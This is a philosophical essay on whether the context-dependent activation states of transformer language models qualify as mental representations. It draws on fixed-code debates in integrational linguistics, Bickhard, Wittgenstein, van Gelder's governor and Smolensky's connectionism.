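# Can the context-dependent internal states of neural networks count as mental representations?

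## What counts as a representation, and what a fixed code is

In philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a mental representation is an internal state that is about something, such as a state in a rat's brain about the rat's position in a maze, or a person's thought about a unicorn. Researchers who study artificial neural networks usually use "representation" more loosely, for the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. It is disputed whether these numbers are ever representations in the philosophical sense. One difficulty is that in a language model, the numbers for a word change with the words around it. An old view in philosophy and linguistics treats representation as a fixed code, in which every sign keeps its meaning wherever it appears. If representation requires such a code, states that change with context may not qualify.

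### How a language model turns text into vectors

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in a table that pairs every token in the vocabulary with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Context plays no part at this stage, so the word "bank" gets the same list in "the loan came from the bank" as in "the river burst its bank". The one exception is word position, which older models add at this stage and newer ones add later (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

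The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them twice. An attention block works out how relevant the other available positions (in a model that predicts the next token, the earlier ones) are to each position and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. A feed-forward block then transforms the list at each position separately and adds the result. Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic for one layer is:

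new state = old state + attention(old state) + feed-forward(old state + attention(old state))

Because every step is an addition, the state at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive structure as a main reason transformers are suited to such study. Context also enters through these additions. After a few layers, the state at "bank" can include contributions from "loan" in the first sentence or from "river" in the second. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into scores for how likely each token is to come next.

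The list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation vector. If it has 4,000 numbers, it is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property appears to vary. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a common way to find one. Researchers take two sets of prompts that differ in a single respect, average the activation vectors for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

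A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off activation vectors, for example whether a noun is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats probing results as an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activation vector and observe the effect on the output. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to identify the activations associated with subject-verb agreement, then modified those activations and improved the model's performance on agreement. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) counts such interventions as stronger evidence about an internal feature's role in producing behaviour.

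### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

A car's fuel gauge illustrates most of the philosophical notion of representation. The needle's position is the vehicle, the physical state that does the representing. The content is what the needle represents, the amount of fuel in the tank. A manufacturer can replace the needle with a row of lights without changing the content. If the float in the tank jams, the needle may point to half while the tank is empty, and then the gauge misrepresents the fuel level. The needle's position still has a physical cause, but it counts as wrong because the gauge is there to indicate fuel and the driver relies on it for that.

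Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers in which "feature" means a neuron or a direction inside the model in one sentence and a dog's snout or the colour red in the next. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, and add that the confusion hides two research questions: what a model represents, and which part or aspect of the model does the representing. An experiment can make progress on either question without answering the other.

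Correlation alone does not determine what a state represents. The fuel gauge's needle correlates with the fuel level, but also with the height of the float and the current in a wire. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem". Suppose that a horse seen in poor light sets off the same brain state that dogs do. The state could be misrepresenting the horse as a dog, or correctly representing "dog, or horse in poor light", and the correlations fit both descriptions. An influential reply that Landau and Keren discuss is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In older versions of this theory, functions come from evolution, which would exclude language models. Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions to come from learning and design, so a network could acquire them through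 training.

### Three levels of representation

Researchers therefore mean different things when they say that a network represents something. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort these usages into three levels in *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They use "internal state" as a neutral term for whatever a researcher measures, whether or not it represents anything.

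At Level 1, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, which means anything it depends on statistically. A person's heart rate therefore represents their excitement, and the activity in a network's hidden layer represents the network's input. This is enough for a computer scientist who wants to know how much task-relevant information survives from one layer to the next. But a Level 1 representation cannot be wrong. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on the right, yet their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Level 1 also doesn't give each state a single content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, and at Level 1 it plausibly represents all of them.

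Level 2 requires that the information be usable, meaning that it bears on the system's goals, is in a format that other parts of the system could process, or both. The standard test is a linear probe, on the assumption that a later layer or brain area could extract whatever a simple classifier can. For example, the retina's output contains information about which object is in view, but that information is too tangled for a linear decoder to extract until later visual areas reformat it.

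Mistakes become possible at Level 2. Baker and colleagues imagine a face-sensitive brain area that responds to an electrical outlet exactly as it does to a face. The area correctly represents "face or outlet" if we consider only the information it carries, but it has made an error if we judge it against the task of recognising people. The researcher chose both that task and the decoder, however, and Level 2 offers no way to settle a disagreement about either choice. A state can also pass every Level 2 test without affecting anything the system does, so Level 2 provides an account of how a system could work.

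Level 3 requires that a state is actually used, meaning that it has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour. The evidence comes mostly from interventions. Electrical stimulation of the face area makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. The equivalent evidence in a language model is that changing a state changes the output in a predictable way. At this level, error can be tied to particular failures, as when a hand closes on empty air because a state had the effect it would have had if an object were there.

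Causal evidence also has limits, because it may not settle what a state represents. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey, but they still argue over whether its content is closer to "frog food" or to "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that have no effect yet, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound and will understand only later.

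Baker and colleagues insist that the levels are not a ranking, since each suits a different kind of research. That seems right as a description of scientific practice, but Level 1 is too weak for the question of context-dependent states. Every state that varies with its input meets it, so the answer would be yes without any experiment. *Language Models as Models of Language* takes a stricter standard from Shea. A pattern of activation represents a property, relative to a task, if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to succeed at the task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property on some inputs. This is roughly Level 3 plus the possibility of error. Even this standard doesn't distinguish mental representations from other kinds, because a system could plausibly have representations at all three levels without having a mind.

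Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that instead of defining representation, philosophers should ask what the notion does for scientists. He says it lets them project the structure of one domain onto another. For example, historians of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, understand its gears by treating them as standing for the sun and moon. Whether the gears "really" represent anything does not matter for Richmond's purposes. On this view, the dispute over fixed codes is largely about which descriptions are helpful. The experiments would matter just as much, because a description that gives one direction one meaning will lead to poor predictions if the direction's role changes with context.

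### Fixed codes and the weakened sense

The notion of a fixed code comes from linguistics, where its critics stated it most sharply. Love (2004), in *Cognition and the language myth*, describes the orthodox view that a language is an inventory of units, each of which pairs a form with one or more meanings and stays the same from one utterance to the next. Signal flags work this way, since each flag has the same message whoever hoists it and whenever. Harris (2010), in *Language Myths, East and West*, treats the fixed code as half of a "myth of semantic invariance"; the other half is the belief that speech transfers thoughts intact from one mind to another. Sutton (2004), in *Representation, levels, and context in integrational linguistics and distributed cognition*, applies the definition to thought as well as language. Thought would be a fixed code if it consisted of determinate correspondences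 between mental forms and their meanings.

A language model's embedding table partly resembles such a code, because it always gives a token the same list of numbers, or vector. But the table doesn't assign meanings to those vectors, and the layers above immediately start adding information from the context. The network's internal states would form a fixed code only if, for example, one pattern or direction stood for rivers in every sentence where it occurred, and the network used that same pattern or direction every time it represented rivers.

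Sutton's own position is that mental representation can survive without this. He defends a "(weakened and contextualized)" notion, on which representations will "not be atomic, independent, or context-free", and argues that objections to fixed codes do not rule it out. He offers a sketch of what such representations might be like rather than a set of conditions. Combined with the standard from Shea, the sketch yields a thesis definite enough to test:

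An internal state represents a content within a range of contexts if it meets three conditions across that range. First, the state carries information about the content. Second, later processing uses the state because it carries that information. Third, the state can occur when the content does not hold, and the processing then goes wrong.

Under the thesis, a representation must still carry information, be used and be capable of error. It does not need a fixed form, because the same content may have a different vehicle outside the range. It also does not need a context-free meaning, because the same vehicle may have a different content there. A state can represent to a greater or lesser degree.

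The "range of contexts" must include more than one occasion, because information is a statistical relation that exists only across multiple cases. In a single case there is no correlation, and no way to tell a correct use of the state from a mistaken one. So even the weakened sense requires some stability across contexts. How far that stability extends in real networks is an empirical question. If it extended almost nowhere, the weakened sense would fail along with the fixed code.

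### Vehicle variation and content variation

A code can fail to be fixed in two ways. Suppose a car's dashboard shows the fuel level with a needle by day and a row of lights at night. The content stays the same while its vehicle, the physical state that carries it, changes. This is vehicle variation. Now suppose a dial normally shows the fuel level but shows the oil level while the driver holds down a button. The needle can stand at the same point in both cases but represent different things, which is content variation.

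The corresponding possibilities in a language model require different evidence. A model might encode whether a sentence's subject is plural along one direction in short sentences and along another when a long clause separates subject from verb. A probe trained on the short sentences would then fail on the long ones, and intervening along the first direction would do little there. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents whether the subject is plural, when only the vehicle of that representation has changed. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that finding one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing to answer does not show that this direction is the only way the model encodes refusal.

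Content variation misleads in the opposite way. Suppose a direction separates true statements from false ones in an encyclopaedia article, but in a novel it separates what is true in the story from what is false in the story. The probe will still produce confident outputs on the novel, but the researcher's label for it will be wrong.

Content variation also requires the rest of the system to respond differently in different contexts. The button on the dashboard changes what the needle means because the driver knows the button is down and thinks about oil instead of petrol. If nothing later in the network responded differently to the direction in the two contexts, there would be little reason to say that its content had changed. The direction might have one broader content in both contexts, or it might misrepresent in one of them.

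Whether a vehicle's content varies also depends on what a researcher takes the vehicle to be. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and affects behaviour connected with each. The content of such a neuron seems to vary if the neuron alone is the vehicle, but it may belong to one pattern across thousands of neurons for the first concept and a different pattern for the second, in which case neither pattern has changed its content. Similarly, the ambiguity of the word "bank" does not by itself show that the states the model computes for the word are ambiguous. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, which requires some stability. They write that a reader may need the sentence to tell which "bank" is meant, but that the concept of a financial institution should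 stay reasonably constant once identified. This is a definition of content, and the vehicles that carry that content may still vary a good deal.

### What "atomic" and "graded" mean

Sutton's phrase denies that representations are atomic, a word that writers on the subject use for at least three properties. One is having a vehicle without parts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* contrasts local schemes, which give each entity its own computing unit, with distributed schemes, which represent each entity as a pattern over many units and use each unit in many patterns. A distributed pattern has parts, so it is not atomic in this sense. But a network could produce the same pattern for "chimpanzee" on every occasion, and that pattern would be a fixed code. Showing that a network's states are distributed therefore does not show that they depend on context.

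A unit can also be called atomic if its meaning does not depend on the meanings of other units. Love traces the modern form of the fixed-code view to Ferdinand de Saussure, and notes that in Saussure's theory one can identify a unit only by contrast with all the others. Saussure's units still form a fixed code, even though they depend on one another.

The third property is having a unique decomposition into features. Researchers often break up activation vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The settings they choose affect how many features they get and how fine those features are. Many regard this as a defect because they assume there is one true set of features to find. Williams and colleagues question that assumption. Biologists describe organisms in terms of organs, cells and molecules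 without supposing that only one of these descriptions is correct. If networks also have several correct descriptions, the lack of a unique decomposition does not count against representation. It also does not show that the representations are non-atomic, since there could be several good decompositions, each into stable units.

The most useful notion for interpretability experiments is the atomic feature, a basic unit of internal coding that keeps its identity across contexts and combines with other units without changing. A representation is non-atomic if it does not fully decompose into such units.

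Being graded is different from being context-dependent. A graded state varies by degree, as the needle of a fuel gauge does, and it can still be atomic. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, each feature in a sparse autoencoder is a fixed direction together with a number that specifies how active the feature is on a given input. A state can also be context-dependent without being graded. Suppose two warning lamps are each either on or off, and the second means "door open" if the first is lit and "low oil" if it is not.

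## Objections to fixed codes and how far they reach

Sutton proposed his weakened notion of representation in reply to integrational linguistics, a school that the Oxford linguist Roy Harris founded. Integrationists deny that languages are fixed codes, and most also deny that people have mental representations. Philosophers in other traditions have attacked representation with arguments that would apply equally to fixed and flexible codes, so anyone defending the weakened notion has to answer those too.

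### Why integrationists reject fixed codes

Harris held that people make signs by using them. Love illustrates the idea with a speed-limit sign. A bus passenger may learn that if he leaves his seat when the bus passes the sign, he will be at the door when the bus stops. He uses the metal disc as a signal to stand up, and the speed limit is irrelevant to him. Someone unfamiliar with road signs might give the disc no meaning at all. On this view, words work the same way. A sound or a mark becomes a sign when someone uses it as one, and its meaning depends on that use.

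Love's argument that a language is not a code has four premises:

1. A code consists of units that its users can recognise as the same on different occasions.
2. A code converts something that already exists into another form, as a cipher converts letters.
3. A language has no such units, except where people treat utterances as the same for some purpose.
4. Nobody can identify the thoughts that a language supposedly converts, apart from the words that express them.

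To support the claim about units, Love asks whether "aluminum" and "aluminium" are the same word. He also considers the sentence "I didn't leave because I was angry", which can mean that anger made the speaker stay or that the speaker left for some other reason. This is one sentence if we count by spelling and two if we count by meaning, and Love thinks no fact independent of context decides which count is right. The problem is harder to see in writing, because an alphabet guarantees that two inscriptions of "butter" consist of the same letters, while speech has no equivalent guarantee.

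To support the claim about thoughts, he imagines seeing a pig in the garden and saying so. Many things go on in the speaker's mind at that moment, but the only way to pick out the thought the words encode is to repeat the words. If the speaker then decides the animal is a warthog, it is unclear whether they have corrected a thought, a description or both.

Harris and Love also consider the case for codes circular. Linguists explain communication by a shared code, and then conclude that languages must be codes because communication succeeds. Harris says he knows of no evidence for the fixed code that avoids this circularity.

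These arguments are not equally strong. "Aluminium" is a borderline case, but a distinction with borderline cases can still have clear ones. Love accepts that people readily recognise regional pronunciations of "butter" as one word, so a linguist could keep a code for the clear cases and use general knowledge to explain the others. Love does show, however, that a code would not be enough. He discusses a passage in which the philosopher Andy Clark mentions "many fishes, such as dolphins and bluefin tuna". Love decided that this was a slip and that Clark had probably added the dolphins late in drafting. He inferred this from his knowledge of writers and their habits, which is not the kind of information found in a dictionary.

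### Clark's representations for action

Clark is an unlikely target for Love, because his book *Being There* (1997) also rejects the picture of the mind as a store of language-like symbols. Clark argues that brains evolved to control bodies and that they represent what the task at hand requires. One of his examples is running to catch a ball. A fielder could in principle compute the ball's whole trajectory, but people seem to use a cheaper method that depends on a single quantity, the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, and we ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, then

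tan(angle) = gt / 2u

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since someone hit the ball and u is its horizontal speed. The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. By running so as to keep the rise steady, the fielder can reach the ball without ever working out where it will come down.

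The state that tracks this quantity seems to represent in the weakened sense. It carries information about whether the ball will land in front of the fielder or behind, the fielder's movements depend on the state because it carries that information, and a misjudged angle of gaze would send the fielder the wrong way. But the state need not be part of any general description of the world.

Love acknowledges that Clark objects only to representations that are inert and neutral about action, but he criticizes Clark's account of language. Clark thinks that people can examine their own reasoning because sentences keep thoughts stable, which is possible because most words keep roughly the same meaning from one sentence to another. Love replies that Clark has the order backwards. People first treat their utterances as repeatable, with the help of writing, and only then come to believe that they share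 a code and have fixed thoughts for it to encode. Clark's account of language therefore brings back the passive store of symbols that he wanted to remove.

Sutton answers that Love has mistaken Clark's remarks about rehearsing sentences for a theory of all mental representation. Clark does not believe thought in general has the form of language. He and Sutton hold that the brain stores many memories in the same set of connections and reconstructs a memory when it needs one. Sentences are useful to such a brain because they are more stable than its own states. This reply seems right. Even if Clark overrates the stability of sentences, the fielder's ability to track a ball doesn't depend on that stability.

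### The hidden premise

Some integrationists go from rejecting codes to rejecting representations. Cowley (2004), in *Contextualizing bodies*, writes that a baby learning to talk, "far from needing 'representations'", relies on joint activity, emotion and anticipation, while adults read more into its behaviour than is there. Sutton reports that integrationists regularly take the rejection of fixed codes to be a rejection of mental representations as well. The inference runs as follows:

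1. No internal state belongs to a fixed code.
2. Whatever represents something does so by belonging to a fixed code.
3. Therefore, no internal state represents anything.

Harris and Love argue for something close to the first line, but their arguments concern languages, and applying them to states of a brain or a network requires a further step. They give no separate argument for the second line, which is the hidden premise. Sutton suspects that integrationists have only one theory of mental representation in mind, Jerry Fodor's language of thought. Fodor proposed that people think in an inner language whose basic symbols are innate and keep their meanings in every combination.

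*In Defense of Representation* (Markman and Dietrich, 2000) argues that psychologists and roboticists have made the same leap, from rejecting one kind of representation to rejecting representation altogether. It defines a "mediating state" as an internal state that carries information about the environment and that a system uses in pursuing its goals. Such a state may be enduring, discrete, compositional (built from parts in definite roles), abstract or governed by rules, but it need not have any of these five properties. Most attacks on representation are attacks on one of them. Markman and Dietrich compare mediating states to birds and particular kinds of representation to eagles, because proving that there are no eagles would not prove that there are no birds.

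The analogy exposes the gap in the inference, but it does not by itself show that mediating states are about anything. Markman and Dietrich say they offer no theory of content. A critic could accept that mediating states exist and still deny that they should be called representations.

Whether the hidden premise is true depends on what "fixed" means. If it means having the same content in every context, the premise is false, because the word "I" still refers even though it refers to a different person when a different person says it. In a looser sense, content is fixed if some rule determines it from the sign and its context, as a rule determines who "I" refers to from who is speaking. The premise is then plausible, since even the weakened sense requires some regularity across a range of contexts. But the bus passenger, who uses the road sign differently from the driver, still uses it the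 same way every morning, and Harris and Love have not shown that internal states lack this looser regularity.

Harris sometimes makes a stronger claim that would close the gap. Sutton reports him as holding that it makes no sense to ask whether a sign is the same in two contexts. If that were true of internal states, they could not carry information, because information depends on repeated cases. Those cases only need to be alike in some respects, though, so it doesn't matter that no two utterances are alike in every respect. Such likeness is hard to deny in neural networks. A researcher can run the same sentence through a model twice and get the same activation vectors, apart from small rounding differences, and can measure how similar the vectors for two different sentences are. Psychologists have evidence that human concepts also shift with context, but even large shifts can be regular.

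### Bickhard on borrowed content

In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard objects that an encoding, in his sense, always gets its content from a representation that someone already has. This objection does not depend on the code being fixed. His standard example is Morse code, in which three dots stand in for the letter S. The dots mean something because the people at each end of the telegraph already know the letter and its pairing with the dots.

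Borrowing content is harmless for Morse code, but Bickhard thinks it is fatal to a theory on which every representation is an encoding. An encoding may stand in for another encoding, and that one for a third, but the chain must end somewhere. The last encoding has no other encoding to get its content from. We could say only that it stands for whatever it stands for, which gives it no content. So if there are any representations, some must get their content in another way.

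Bickhard adds that theorists often overlook the problem because they act as the missing interpreter themselves. A biologist notices that certain activity in a frog's retina correlates with certain patterns of light, and concludes that the activity encodes the light. The biologist knows about both the activity and the light, but the frog responds to its retinal activity without any independent access to the light to compare it with. Correlation is also too common to be sufficient for representation, since every lawful regularity in nature involves it.

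Making a code depend on context doesn't avoid this objection. In the Enigma cipher machine of the Second World War, rotors moved with every keystroke, so the letter A might become K the first time and Q the next. The cipher text still meant nothing without someone who knew the settings. Bickhard's argument therefore doesn't depend on the hidden premise, and it threatens a common practice in interpretability. A researcher who trains a probe on singular and plural nouns and then labels a direction "plural" is in the same position as the biologist with the frog, because the label is the researcher's own term.

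The argument succeeds against a theory that treats correlation as enough for representation. It has less force against the weakened sense, which also requires that later processing uses the state because of the information it carries. This use does not require knowledge of a code. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, calls some cells in the frog's retina bug detectors partly because the frog responds to their firing in a way that suits catching bugs. The frog can respond this way without any part of it looking up what the firing stands for.

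Bickhard would say this explains how the frog survives but leaves out what the firing represents for the frog. However, he can't require the frog to know that the firing is paired with bugs, because that knowledge would itself need content and his regress would start again. His own theory doesn't require this. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) describes representation as emerging in a particular kind of function. Roughly, a frog's state represents by indicating that a tongue flick will lead to eating, and it is in error if the frog gets a pebble instead. Like Clark, Bickhard keeps representation and ties it to action.

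### Correctness and shared practice

In his later philosophy, Ludwig Wittgenstein questions what could make any use of a sign correct. In his example, someone keeps a diary and writes "S" whenever a certain private sensation returns. If only the writer's impression determines whether the sensation is the same one, whatever seems right to the writer is right. Nobody could use "S" wrongly, so Wittgenstein concludes that "S" has no meaning. Fenoglio (2026) applies Wittgenstein's question about correct use to language models in *Asymmetric Communication*.

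In his version of a related argument about rules, Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If this person now answers 125 to "68 + 57", nothing in their past answers makes 125 correct and 5 a mistake. Examining a machine's wiring would not solve the problem, because even if the wiring guarantees that the machine prints 125, the machine could have been meant to quadd and have a fault.

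Fenoglio combines these points with Robert Brandom's theory of meaning. Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment, for which other speakers can demand reasons and whose consequences they can hold the speaker to. The resulting argument has three premises:

1. A sign has meaning only if there is a difference between using it correctly and using it incorrectly.
2. No fact about an isolated system creates this difference, but a community whose members hold one another to account does.
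3. A language model undertakes no commitments in such a community, and the people who use its output do all the assessing.

Fenoglio concludes that the meaning of a model's output lies with those people. He says that neither more capable models nor evidence that a model can report on its own internal states would change this, because meaning depends on the system's position in a practice. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that position.

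This argument does not involve codes or rely on the hidden premise. If it applied to internal states, it would threaten the third condition of the weakened sense, that a state can be in error. But Brandom and Wittgenstein do not deny that there are representations. The usual explanation starts with what words represent and uses this to explain which inferences are good. On this view, "it is red" implies "it is coloured" because "red" stands for red things, which all have a colour. Brandom starts with the inferences. He then explains what it is for talk to be about something through the way speakers report one another's commitments, as when I say of the man in the corner that you believe he is a spy. Representation comes late in this account, but Brandom still sets out to explain it. Fenoglio similarly writes that, for Wittgenstein, it is a mistake to treat representation as the general form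 of meaning, but not to think that it sometimes occurs.

The objection also concerns a particular kind of correctness. A parrot that reliably squawks "red" at red things has, in Brandom's view, asserted nothing, because it doesn't grasp what follows from something's being red. We can accept this and still say that a frog that snaps at a pebble has made an error, even though no community of frogs holds it to account. It would be consistent to reply that the frog's error exists only in the judgement of biologists, but that would rule out representation in frogs and newborn babies whether their internal states were context-dependent or formed a fixed code. Whether training can give a network's states a standard of correctness, as evolution may do for the frog's, is a separate question.

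In *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, Wallis (2026) uses Wittgenstein's imaginary builders, who have words only for types of building stone, to explain language models. A child in this community learns to fetch a slab when the builder calls "slab!". Wallis argues that the child does not need to know that the word refers to slabs. The child needs a way of detecting things it can carry and a habit that connects the sound with an activity. If the builder has often asked for three blocks and then a pyramid, the child can remember the sequence and pick up a pyramid after the third block, without knowing that the builder is making a tower. Wallis thinks that language models work like this and have captured human practices, which he contrasts with forming distributed representations of symbols.

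Wallis rejects a model of the world as made up of things, but he still describes language models as working over "representations of practices". The child's state after three blocks would qualify as a representation in the weakened sense, since it carries information about what the builder will want, guides what the child does next, and is wrong if the builder wants a fourth block. Wallis's account fits the child better than the language model, because he says the child's tokens get their meaning from its own activities, such as carrying slabs, and notes that language models do not pick up slabs or blocks.

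### Control without representation

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that James Watt's governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine, does a job that seems to require representation without using any. An engine's flywheel tends to speed up or slow down as the load and the steam pressure change. A computer could correct this by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating how far to adjust the steam valve, making the adjustment and repeating the process. The governor controls the speed without these steps. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine runs faster, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

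Standard mechanics gives the movement of the arms. If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, ω the speed of the flywheel, n a constant for the gearing, l the length of the arm, g the acceleration due to gravity and r a constant for friction, then

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

The flywheel's speed affects the angle through ω, and the angle affects the speed through the valve. Van Gelder thinks minds may be more like this system than like computers. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) presents the general claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as an open empirical hypothesis.

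Bechtel sets out van Gelder's four arguments against saying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine. First, people explain the governor without mentioning representations. Second, a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation. Third, there is not even a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. Fourth, the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship that van Gelder considers too subtle for the concept of representation.

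Bechtel answers each objection. People explain the governor without using the word "representation" because the device is so simple, but their explanations rely on the idea. The valve cannot respond to the flywheel's speed directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into something the valve could use. Because the valve uses the arms' angle this way, the angle does more than correlate with the speed. The angle lags behind changes in speed and so is briefly wrong, but representations can be wrong. The angle and the speed also influence each other, but one thing can stand in for another and also help to change it.

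The equation supports Bechtel on the lag. When the arms have settled, their speed and acceleration are zero, which leaves cos θ = g / l(nω)². With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 48 degrees when the spindle makes 67 turns a minute and about 59 degrees at 76 turns. Each working speed therefore has one settled angle, and the arms depart from it only while the speed is changing. This pairing is closer to a fixed code than most of what happens in a language model, except that its values vary continuously.

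So the governor seems to represent in the weakened sense, which shows how little that sense requires, since nobody thinks a governor has a mind. Van Gelder's most interesting argument, that mentioning representations adds nothing to the equation, doesn't depend on the hidden premise. The equation predicts everything the arms will do, but it doesn't explain why an engineer would connect the arms to the valve, or why a governor with a jammed arm has gone wrong. Saying that the angle stands for the speed helps explain both.

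Other parts of van Gelder's case concern the form of representations. He and his co-editor Robert Port wrote that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation", and that the difference is that their rules apply to numbers rather than symbols. A transformer's rules also apply to numbers, since its layers add and multiply them without regard to what they might mean. Markman and Dietrich point out that the governor keeps no record of its past, and that a learning system must have some lasting states. In a neural network these are the connection weights, which persist while the activation vectors change.

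The governor is also always connected to the engine it controls. Sutton observes that people can often think about distant or abstract things without a notebook or other aid, and that this seems to require an internal stand-in for what is absent. A language model answering a question about Paris has the text of the question, but it is not connected to the city at that moment the way the governor is connected to the engine.

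### Whether word vectors are empty

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz uses language models to revive the claim that there is nothing for internal states to represent. He asks readers to imagine tablets from a lost civilisation. Someone finds an algorithm that predicts the symbols on the right side of each tablet from those on the left, but does not know what any of them mean. Barenholtz thinks a language model is in the same position with our own texts. It places each word at an address in a high-dimensional space, defined only by its position relative to the others. "There is no content at the address," he writes. Since the model can nevertheless produce fluent language, he concludes that words get their meaning from what they lead to, which may be more words, images or actions, rather than by pointing to the world.

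Phillip Hart, a reader, commented on the essay that the patterns in language did not create themselves. Children learn words partly by hearing people use them for things around them, and a model learns from the record such people leave. Hart concludes that a model's language is "almost ghostly or empty". He and Barenholtz therefore agree about the model but disagree about whether human language works the same way.

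Another reader compared Barenholtz's view to Harris's, and both do reject the idea that words are labels for ready-made thoughts. But Barenholtz's view requires symbols that recur, because an algorithm can find patterns only if it can treat two marks as the same symbol. Love thinks writing has such symbols and speech does not. A language model gets its units from writing, through a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so its success is weak evidence about speech or about the situated acts in which, according to Harris, people make signs.

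Barenholtz's description of the addresses is roughly right for the embedding table of a model trained only on text, but it doesn't settle whether the context-dependent states in later layers represent anything. A vector may also still have content even if it has only relations to other vectors. A dot on a map, for example, has no content stored inside it, but it can stand for Paris because of where it lies among the other dots and because people use the map to get around France.

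The tablet example does not show that the algorithm's states lack content. Suppose the left side of each tablet records a harvest and the right side records the tax due on it. To predict the tax, the algorithm must compute a state that varies with the size of the harvest. That state will carry information about the harvest, whether or not anyone can read the tablets, and also about the shapes of the marks on the left. Correct predictions are compatible with either content, so a model's skill at predicting text cannot show whether its states are about harvests or about nothing.

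## Smolensky's context-dependent constituents and the argument over compositionality

Jerry Fodor, whose language of thought the integrationists had in mind, argued that the mind must have symbols that keep their meanings, because without them nobody could explain why people who can think one thought can also think certain others. In 1988 he and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this argument against connectionism, the research programme that models the mind with artificial neural networks. Paul Smolensky, then at the University of Colorado, defended connectionism with the first detailed account of a network representation whose parts change with context.

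### Why thought seems to need stable parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, accept that connectionist networks have representations but argue that these representations lack structure. On the "classical" theory they defend, the mind builds complex representations out of simpler ones, as a speaker builds sentences out of words. The content of the whole depends on the contents of the parts and on their arrangement, a property known as compositionality. Mental processes also respond to the arrangement, so a rule that leads from "P and Q" to "P" works whatever P and Q are.

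Their main evidence is that thought is systematic. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, gives further examples. Anyone who can think of a cup of black coffee can also think of a black cup of coffee, and anyone who can infer "P and Q" from "P and Q and R" can also infer "P" from "P and Q".

If thoughts have parts, it is easy to explain systematicity, the fact that someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Both thoughts use the same symbols for John, loving and Mary, and the same way of combining them. But this explanation works only if each symbol contributes the same thing, or nearly the same thing, to both thoughts. If the symbol for John meant something unrelated in the second thought, being able to think the first would not guarantee being able to think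 the second. Systematicity therefore seems to require constituents that keep their identity across contexts.

A simple network with one unit for each whole thought could have a unit for "John loves Mary" without having one for "Mary loves John". If the network instead has one unit for each concept, both thoughts turn on the same three units, so its state is the same for both. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that making each concept a pattern over many units does not help. They conclude that connectionists either fail to explain systematicity or explain it with networks that implement a language of thought. In the second case, connectionism describes the mind's hardware and leaves the classical theory unchanged.

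Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replies that this argument would rule out even networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn accept. A neural network can implement a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, and they agree that such a network could have compositional representations, but their reasoning about units and patterns applies to it too. Chalmers traces the mistake to their assumption that a concept always stays at the same place in a network. A Turing machine can write the same symbol on different squares of its tape at different times, and a network can use different patterns for the same concept, depending on what it combines the concept with. Chalmers holds that this variation makes compositional structure possible in a network but doesn't guarantee it.

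### The coffee example

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, agrees that mental states have constituents but denies that these constituents behave like symbols. In the networks he describes, each unit stands for something finer than an everyday concept, and a concept such as coffee corresponds to a pattern over many units. To show how one might find that pattern, he borrows an example that Pylyshyn suggested in a 1984 debate. Subtracting the network's representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee should leave its representation of coffee.

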